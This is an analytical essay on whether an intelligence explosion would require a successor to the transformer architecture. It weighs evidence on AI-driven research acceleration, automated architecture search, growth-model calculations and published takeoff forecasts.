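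People have looked for a better architecture. RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba all replace attention with a compact memory, so processing long texts takes less computation. A commenter in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* says that these designs match the transformer but don't substantially exceed it, and concludes that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Some developers combine attention with these alternatives. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers.

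This record is a reason to doubt that another way of arranging the layers will bring a gain as large as the transformer's. But the challengers have had much less compute and tuning than the transformer, and small tests can miss a design whose advantage grows with scale. The challengers also learn the same way as the transformer, by predicting text, and as another commenter replied, that shared approach could be the bottleneck. If so, their failure would be little evidence about a design that learns differently.

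### Will current methods stall?

Several prominent researchers think today's approach will stall before it reaches human-level intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that current models generalise far worse than people and that AI was returning to an "age of research". Yann LeCun has long argued that learning from text is too narrow and that AI needs to learn how the physical world behaves. Byrnes goes furthest, saying that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever their developers add.

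Progress has continued since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models trained to reason. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizons of public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. AI has improved even more at mathematics. In the 2025 discussion of Byrnes's essay, a commenter who works with mathematics complained that OpenAI's o3 failed at least 95% of the time when asked to prove anything nontrivial, and the following year AI produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

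These results are strong evidence against predictions of an early stall, but weaker evidence against the claim that progress needs new ideas. Training models to reason was a new idea, even though the models were still transformers. Astral Codex Ten describes it as one of only two bends in the long-run trends, and too small to count as the paradigm shift that some critics of Bio Anchors expected. Leading companies also keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't rule out that some of the latest gains came from a larger change.

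The most specific remaining complaint is that models don't keep learning on the job. A person improves for months after starting a job, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argues that imitating people can't teach a model to keep learning. If a language model did learn continually, he says, the ability would come from separate code that gathers new data and retrains the model.

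In practice, developers mostly work around the problem of continual learning. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats it as managing the text in a model's context. For instance, a model can write notes and read them later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such methods will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models handle memory better. These methods let a model use a fact it learned yesterday, but it is less clear that they can give it a skill that takes months of practice.

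Needing many more examples than a person does could seriously handicap a model even if it updated itself. A reader of Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an assistant that learns 100 times more slowly than a person, so a colleague would have to demonstrate a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 to 10. But copies of an AI can share what they learn, so a company with thousands of them might gather that many demonstrations in a day.

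Byrnes's standard for human-like intelligence is an AI that founds a company and builds it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. No AI is known to have done this. A software intelligence explosion requires less, since the AI only has to do AI research well. Many research tasks have clear scores and give quick feedback, which makes them easier to train on than running a company. Language models could therefore fall short of Byrnes's standard for years and still automate much of the work of improving AI.

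## Could AI systems find a new architecture themselves?

AI systems already do much of the daily work of AI research at the leading companies, so if progress requires a new architecture, they might find it. They now mostly write code, run experiments and fix faults. Inventing an architecture also takes an idea worth trying and the judgement to keep working on it before the results look good. There is less evidence on whether AI systems can supply such ideas and judgement, and it is less favourable.

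### How long AI can work alone

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. If the trend continued, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, about one working year, in roughly 22 months.

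METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and agents do worse on the jobs that researchers actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that the gap between benchmark results and real work is widening.

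Part of that gap may come from researchers giving agents harder jobs as the agents improve. OpenAI warns of this effect, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The success rate also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

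### Code written and research speed gained

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research differ tenfold, mostly because they measure different things.

| What is measured | Company | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Staff members' guesses about their own productivity | Anthropic | 12× |
| Code per engineer | Anthropic | 8× |
| Pace of improvement in models' benchmark scores | Anthropic | 1.9× |
| Value of agents, in terms of the staff a team would give up to keep them | OpenAI | 1.7× |
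| Pace of improvement in models' benchmark scores | OpenAI | 1.2× |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality.

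Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies more than a doubling of each researcher's output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. A common formula from economics shows why the answer is open:

output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here s is the weight of coding in research. If other work stays the same and s is one third, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. If s is one fifth, the same increase in code raises output by only about 50%.

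Doubling each researcher's output need not double a company's progress, which also depends on experiments and on how well its teams' work fits together. The most direct evidence on progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks at the company with access to internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The 1.9× in the table comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

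METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.8. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. METR dismissed the 12× figure as very weak evidence because it came from informal polls that staff answered with little effort.

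The result is higher than some close observers expected. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Compute also kept growing throughout, and METR ruled out only that training compute had started to grow faster, so the doubling doesn't show what AI would achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

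OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. On its version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2× Epoch AI's estimate of 14 from late 2024 onwards. This ratio is rough and could understate the change, because the two versions give different scores and the periods overlap. OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Someone indifferent to that trade thinks 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without, which makes the agents worth about 1.7×. Like the 12×, this is an opinion, but people may answer more carefully when they have to say what they would give up.

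### Ideas and judgement

Most of this speed-up comes from AI helping people carry out their own plans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title as the November one, sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Staff told OpenAI that people were still the main source of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas. But researchers in pretraining, where a new architecture would matter most, said they had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

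Anthropic seems to be in a similar position. In co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, looks more closely at research judgement. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave frontier agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and compute. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their model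 budget unspent.

This test covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But this particular mistake would hurt a search for architectures, because a design that scales well can fail its first small test.

### What automated searches have found

Automated architecture search is older than today's AI agents. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) used a program that mutated the basic operations of a transformer, trained the resulting models and kept the best. Most of the gain came from two changes: squaring the output of a simple function inside each layer, and adding a small step before attention that mixes neighbouring positions in the text. At 1.9 billion parameters, the new design needed a third of the ordinary transformer's training compute to reach the same performance, and its advantage grew with scale.

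That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 3×, from a search that didn't use a language model as a researcher. Nvidia later used one component of the design, the squared function, in Nemotron-4, a much larger model with 340 billion parameters. The full design never replaced the ordinary transformer, and Nvidia's use of one component doesn't show that the whole 3× gain holds at that scale.

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system in which language models invent new architectures. One part reads summaries of human research and past results, proposes a design and writes the code. Another trains the model and fixes errors, and a third analyses the outcome for the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments using 20,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $40,000 at $2 an hour.

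The designs were all forms of linear attention, which uses a compact memory, as Mamba does. ASI-ARCH first tested them in models with about 20 million parameters. Liu and colleagues then retrained about 400 promising ones with 340 million parameters, and 106 of them beat the human-designed models used for comparison. The best scored about one percentage point higher than those models on average across a set of standard tests.

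The paper's title compares this to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, but the result is much more modest. Picking the best results from hundreds of noisy tests selects partly for luck, so as a check, Liu and colleagues trained five of the designs for longer, on 15 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is over three million times larger, and the paper doesn't show whether the gains would last near that scale. The system also didn't try to beat the full attention that most leading models use. ASI-ARCH shows that AI can propose, build and test designs by itself at low cost, and that doing so yields small gains within a family of architectures people had already invented.

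Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has had more practical success with a narrower target. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). It sped up a routine used in training Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The gain holds at full scale because the faster routine does the same mathematics as the old one, but it is small and did not change the architecture.

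In METR's test, agents could make a wider range of changes to speed up a small model's training. The task came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which entrants may change the architecture, the training algorithm or the low-level code. Since May 2024, people have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps that averaged about 4% each. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

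Comparing the agents' 1.5% with the human average is somewhat unfair, because the agents started after people had taken the easiest gains. But automated researchers would be in the same position if familiar designs ran out, and the agents in this test made almost no progress from there.

### New ideas or new combinations?

So far, AI systems have mostly recombined known parts. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but that many weren't very original. Liu and colleagues had a language model trace where ASI-ARCH's ideas came from. For the 106 winning designs, it attributed about 49% of the ideas to human papers, 45% to the system's analysis of its own experiments and only 7% to original thinking. Across all the designs, the original share was 10%, so original ideas were slightly less common among the winners. The winners also tended to share a few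 familiar components, such as gates that control how much information passes through.

These percentages depend on how a language model classified originality, and they don't prove that recombination can't produce a new architecture. The transformer was largely a recombination of attention, residual connections and normalisation, which all existed by 2017. The bold step was to remove the recurrent network that attention had until then supported. A system good at recombining parts could in principle make a step like that. ASI-ARCH was unlikely to, because it started from one design and made changes within the same family.

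An AI system might also do better with more freedom and more compute. One of ASI-ARCH's small tests works out to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a frontier training run uses as much compute as about 800 million such tests. A company could test more designs at small scale in a month than people have published in the history of the field, but it would still need a way to tell which ones are worth testing at 10²⁴ FLOP.

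### Would people have found it already?

One objection to Byrnes is that someone would already have found a far better design if one existed. The same objection applies to any new architecture. Many thousands of people work on machine learning, companies would earn billions from a large improvement, and Barnett's figures suggest that inventing a new architecture need not take much compute. Each failed attempt to replace the transformer also makes it a little less likely that an easy improvement remains.

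How much less likely depends on how thorough the search has been, and a recent case from theoretical computer science gives a reason not to assume it was thorough. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Checking every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Uwe Schöning found an algorithm that takes about 1.334ⁿ steps. Twenty years later the best known algorithm still took about 1.307ⁿ, and such slow progress made it look as if algorithms were approaching a limit.

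AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis stated that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems with n variables. Most experts believed it, and many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it. OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof on 26 October, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of Anthropic's internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

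Very able people had therefore searched for decades, with shrinking gains, and missed something fundamental. The simpler proofs suggest that they missed it because they were looking in the wrong places, rather than because it was enormously complicated. The same could be true of architectures, where nearly all the effort has gone into variations on a few designs that suit existing chips.

One case doesn't show how often this happens. When AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the experts had been right about the answer. The incentives also differ, because people who believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis had little reason to look for an algorithm that would refute it, whereas AI companies have a strong incentive to look for a better architecture. The refutation greatly weakens the argument that someone would already have found a better architecture if one existed, but it provides no positive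 evidence that one exists, and the main argument for that is still the human brain.

### A proof is cheap to check

Mathematical ideas are easier to test than new AI architectures. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply and conclusively, so an AI system can produce thousands of failed attempts, discard them and learn from the few that work. AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needs 49. Simple algebra likewise confirms that this method is correct.

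An architecture has no such test. Someone has to train a model with it, and the result holds only for that model's size, data and settings. In the speedrun, where the model trains in two minutes, METR needed careful repeat measurements to tell a 1% gain from noise. A design whose advantage appears only at large scale might need a run a million times bigger, and the shortage of experiment compute limits how many such designs a company can try. Poor feedback also makes it harder to train AI systems for this kind of search, since reinforcement learning needs many attempts with reliable scores.

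Some results in AI research, such as AlphaEvolve's faster routine, are as easy to check as a proof. Mathematics can also settle what an architecture is able to compute. Zhu and colleagues, for example, proved that a small transformer can search many paths at once in continuous vectors. But their proof doesn't show whether training will lead a large model to use that ability on real problems. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns problems that grow without limit, and mathematicians could accept it without running the algorithm on a single large example. No theory of deep learning yet lets anyone confirm how well a frontier model will work without running it, so AI researchers looking for a successor to the transformer would have to extrapolate from small training runs and pay for a few big ones.

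## How fast would takeoff be with and without a new architecture?

Takeoff could be fast without a new architecture if gradual improvements came quickly enough, and it could be slow even with a new architecture if each large test took months. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulations for Forethought provide the most detailed estimate for gradual improvement alone.

### Forethought's simulations

The simulations start when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but the company's compute for experiments stays the same. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that software progress speeds up by a factor of only 2 to 32, with a median of 8. After that, progress accelerates or slows depending on r.

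They express the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, and assume that half of that progress came from software and half from more compute. With compute fixed, software has to supply both halves, so three years of AI progress takes six years' worth of software progress.

| Outcome | Chance, starting from full automation | Chance, with a gradual build-up |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 59% |
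| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 32% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 24% |

The last column comes from a version in which AI helps more and more with research over five years before taking it over completely. This version starts earlier, when software is further from its limits, so Davidson and Houlden give it a higher r.

For comparison, GPT-2 came out about three years before the first version of ChatGPT, which came out about three years before OpenAI's o3. Six years of progress is a million-fold increase in effective compute. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that such an increase could turn 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

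The 57% figure is weaker evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration than it seems. Six years of software progress in one year requires an average speed-up of six. The median simulation starts at eight, so progress could slow down and still average six. Ten years of progress requires an average speed-up of twenty, and only about one simulation in six starts that high, so the others have to accelerate to reach it.

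The simulations leave out major paradigm shifts, and thirty years of progress in one year would require one. They also leave out the possibility that ideas run out soon after AI takes over the research. The table therefore understates the chances of both very large and very small explosions, which are the cases where a new architecture would matter most.

### *AI 2027* and later forecasts

The takeoff in *AI 2027* is faster than in most of Forethought's simulations. In the scenario, AI becomes better at coding than any person in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. Davidson and Houlden's model gives a roughly 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind the scenario.

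The *AI 2027* forecasters used a different method that relied less on r. They estimated how long people would need to get from each stage to the next without AI, and then how much AI would speed up the work. By Forethought's account, they put the speed-up at 5× for a superhuman coder and 417× for a superhuman AI researcher. A step that would take people 20 years would take four years with the first speed-up and two and a half weeks with the second. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how soon AI acquires excellent research judgement, the main thing the superhuman coder lacks.

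The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. A later start doesn't necessarily mean a slower takeoff, but a 2026 revision did slow the takeoff somewhat by adding the time needed to train a new model before software improvements can help with research. One of the forecasters also imposes a six-month minimum on a quarter of the simulations, to allow for delays that the model leaves out. The model measures AI by its effective compute, so it doesn't represent a new architecture separately.

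METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts AI progress without relying on full automation of coding or superhuman research judgement. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Even so, its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, about a year and a half after the AI Futures Model's fast timelines reach superintelligence. In most of its simulations, research output grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Compute keeps growing in this model, so it doesn't describe a software-only explosion, but it suggests that existing trends could produce an enormous change within a decade.

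### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, because each input to AI research has steeply diminishing returns that would remain even if AI did all the work. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

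Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* gives the example of OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If output grows as a power of input, the exponent here is about 0.1, and doubling output would take roughly 1,000 times the input. But the comparison probably understates what the agents contributed, because experiments also need compute and the count doesn't measure their quality.

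The optimistic forecasts assume much better returns to extra labour. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation. According to Naam, doubling the research workforce in their model makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. With Forethought's central value of p, 0.3, it makes software improve only 1.2 times as fast. If r is 1.9, a tenfold increase in pace takes about 5 doublings of software under Chan and colleagues' assumption and 23 under Forethought's.

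Naam thinks even the kind of assumption Forethought makes is too generous for large teams of AI agents. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents speeds up work, but the benefit on harder problems soon levels off. OpenAI may have provided a counterexample when it used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. That is fair, but the result does show that a large team of agents can solve a problem that people had failed to solve for generations.

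Naam's gap is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found. Their figures put the loop at about 60% of the strength it needs, but they relied on engineers' reports that AI had made them four times as productive. If the true figure was 1.8, roughly AI's contribution to the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, the same calculation puts the loop at about a quarter of the required strength. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different periods, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is about how much AI helps today.

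Both estimates also cover a period when people did much of the work. The loop should get stronger as AI takes over more tasks, so neither estimate rules out a later explosion. Naam expects the loop to need conceptual breakthroughs to sustain itself, and he thinks running many agents in parallel helps much less with finding those than with speeding up searches. If he is right on both points, a software intelligence explosion depends on a new architecture or something comparable, and automated research may be slow to find it.

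### What a new design would do to the pace

In the growth equations, the effect of a new design depends on whether it makes later improvements harder to find. The following calculation is illustrative and not from a published study. Suppose AI already does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. A new design then makes the software 100 times as good in a single step, meaning it helps research as much as running 100 times as many copies would.

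In the law of motion, better software raises the growth rate by supplying more AI labour and lowers it by using up easy ideas:

growth rate of S = constant × S^p × S^(−p/r)

If p is 0.5, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 100^0.5, which is 10. The loss of easy ideas divides it by 100^(0.5/r), which is about 6.8 when r is 1.2 and 17.8 when r is 0.8.

| Case | Effect of extra labour | Effect of harder ideas | Growth rate afterwards |
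|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder as usual, r = 1.2 | ×10 | ÷6.8 | 1.5× |
| Ideas get harder as usual, r = 0.8 | ×10 | ÷17.8 | 0.56× |
| Ideas get no harder | ×10 | none | 10× |

If ideas get harder to find as usual, the new design acts like many ordinary improvements made at once. It moves the company 6.6 doublings along the same curve, to a growth rate it would have reached anyway. The benefit is the time saved, which could be small. At Forethought's median starting speed, software doubles about every 11 days, so those doublings would otherwise have taken about two months if r is 1.2 and about three months if r is 0.8.

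The bottom row describes a design that opens up as many easy improvements as it uses up, so the effect lasts much longer. Even if r were 0.8 for all later improvements, growth would stay above its old rate for about 27 more doublings, a hundred-million-fold gain, unless software reached its limits first.

The transformer's history gives some evidence both for and against the idea that a new architecture makes further improvements easier to find. Small refinements to the transformer added little, which suggests it didn't open up many easy improvements of that kind. But training on chains of thought produced large gains, and might not have worked nearly as well on an LSTM.

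The 10× result also depends on p. At Forethought's central value of 0.3, it falls to 4×, and the other two results become 1.3× and 0.7×. So a shortage of experiment compute could remove much of the advantage of even a very good design.

The same equation gives how often new designs must arrive to keep software progress from slowing. Every doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^p through extra labour, but a doubling that uses up easy ideas also divides it by 2^(p/r). The growth rate therefore holds steady if the share of doublings that use up easy ideas equals r and the rest come from new designs that leave later improvements no harder to find. When r is 0.8, new designs have to supply one doubling in five. If Naam's estimate means that r is between 0.1 and 0.2, they have to supply 80–90% of doublings. An explosion would then need a nearly continuous supply of new designs, and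 a single successor to the transformer would not be enough.

Byrnes's sudden takeoff falls outside this calculation, because his design would get close to superintelligence before AI did much of the research.

### The time it takes to train a new model

The calculation assumes the company can use its new design at once, but it would first have to train a model. Training a leading model currently takes about three months. Gradual improvements can often avoid this wait because developers can give an existing model better tools or more post-training. A new architecture usually requires training from scratch, and Nanbeige's developers got better results that way even with loops.

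A more efficient design can take less time to train. If it needs a hundredth of the compute, the same chips could in principle match the result of a 90-day run in under a day, but the new model would be no better than the old one. To get a better model, a developer would have to use some of the efficiency gain for performance instead of speed.

Davidson and Houlden include this trade-off in one version of their simulations. By their rough estimate, software in an accelerating explosion has to double about five times for the pace of progress to double. If training time must also halve whenever the pace doubles, the company needs a sixth doubling to make up for the shorter training. Including the trade-off barely changes the results, partly because training time has the opposite effect in simulations where progress is slowing down.

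Ord gives training time a bigger role. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop its generation time, and shows that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a generation could never take less than a month, at most twelve could fit in a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, because each generation could improve on the last by a larger factor than the one before.

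A minimum training time limits how often capabilities can jump but not how big each jump can be. Ord points out that larger jumps between models give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A new architecture could also cause a large jump, since a company might go straight from its best transformer to a full-sized model of the new design.

### Reaching other fields

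Takeoff also includes the step from AI research to most other fields, where a new architecture could matter more because running a business or treating patients gives slower and less reliable feedback than programming or mathematics. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that forecasts of takeoff in under a year assume AI will soon develop a learning algorithm as efficient as people's. It says this will probably require new paradigms.

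Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

These views are compatible. AI built on existing architectures might automate AI research quickly but take years to learn other work. An architecture that learned from a handful of demonstrations could remove much of that delay. Without one, AI could be far ahead of people in programming and mathematics for some time before it surpassed them in medicine or management. Chan and colleagues make a similar point and add that such a gap would give society more time to respond.

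### Three possible paths

No study has directly compared takeoff with and without new architectures. The entries below are rough judgements based on the simulations, the 100-fold calculation and the evidence on compute.

| Path | Speed | Warning time | Dependence on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains only | Three or more years of progress in one is plausible, but progress slows if r is below 1 | Months or years of rising automation | High if experiments must grow with the largest models, otherwise moderate |
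| One new design | A jump, then between about half and ten times the earlier pace | Possibly no longer than one training run | At least one large test, and more chips if the gain grows with scale |
| Repeated new designs | Could exceed ten years of progress in one | The first new design gives some warning, and later ones may follow quickly | Very high unless small tests become reliable |

The warning times depend on what companies disclose. Rising automation has many visible signs, including changes in hiring, spending and the speed of new releases, but a single design could stay inside one company until a finished model showed how well it worked.

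A faster takeoff would also increase the leading company's advantage. Ord warns that self-improvement could widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Suppose a rival is always three months behind. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, as it has recently, the leader has about 1.8 times as much as the rival. If progress runs ten times as fast, those three months contain two and a half years of progress at the recent rate, and the leader has about 300 times as much.

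On the gradual path, rivals would automate their own research at about the same time, and a company with more chips could catch up. A secret architecture could put one company ahead much more abruptly. But the lead might not last, because an idea that fits in a short paper is easy to leak or steal. Rivals with similar AI might also find it themselves, much as OpenAI and Anthropic both produced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. If the design's advantage grew with scale, a rival with more chips could gain more from it than the company that found it.

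### Early signs of each path

Some signs of the gradual path are already visible. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, the company had said a few days earlier, in the filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. But the essay also reports sceptics' objection that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

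The best test would therefore be a period in which compute grew more slowly. If software kept improving at the same rate, gradual gains could probably sustain an acceleration. If it slowed along with compute, much of the recent progress must have depended on new chips. Current evidence on costs weighs against an explosion. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress costs more than the last.

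Companies could provide better evidence without waiting for compute growth to slow. Chan and colleagues propose that they report how much of their research AI produces, how fast their algorithms become more efficient, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Companies could also report how much of the efficiency gain came from data, post-training and architecture. If a company's AI labour grew tenfold while gains on its existing architecture stayed flat, that would suggest familiar improvements were running out. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts something like this, on the grounds that adding more agents leads to more repetition and wasted work.

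Controlled training runs should give the clearest evidence of a better architecture. Its loss would fall faster with compute than a transformer's, or it would match a transformer's performance with far less data. Outsiders would more likely see scores rise on many unrelated tests at once without a matching rise in training compute. News that a model uses an unusual architecture is not enough evidence of such an advance, since GPT-6 Astra reportedly used one and most measures of its performance stayed close to the existing trend.

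After such a jump, researchers could tell which row of the 100-fold calculation applied by how quickly they found further small improvements. If they quickly found many, the new design had probably made new ideas available, and growth could be several times faster than before. If improvements were as hard to find as they had been for the transformer, the jump would be mostly a one-time gain.

Developing one new architecture after another would require AI systems to get much better at predicting which designs will work at full scale. Companies could test this ability now by having AI rank several designs after small experiments, then training a few of them, including some it ranked low, with much more compute. If the rankings held up, each new architecture would need fewer large tests, and a company could train the next one as soon as it had enough free chips.
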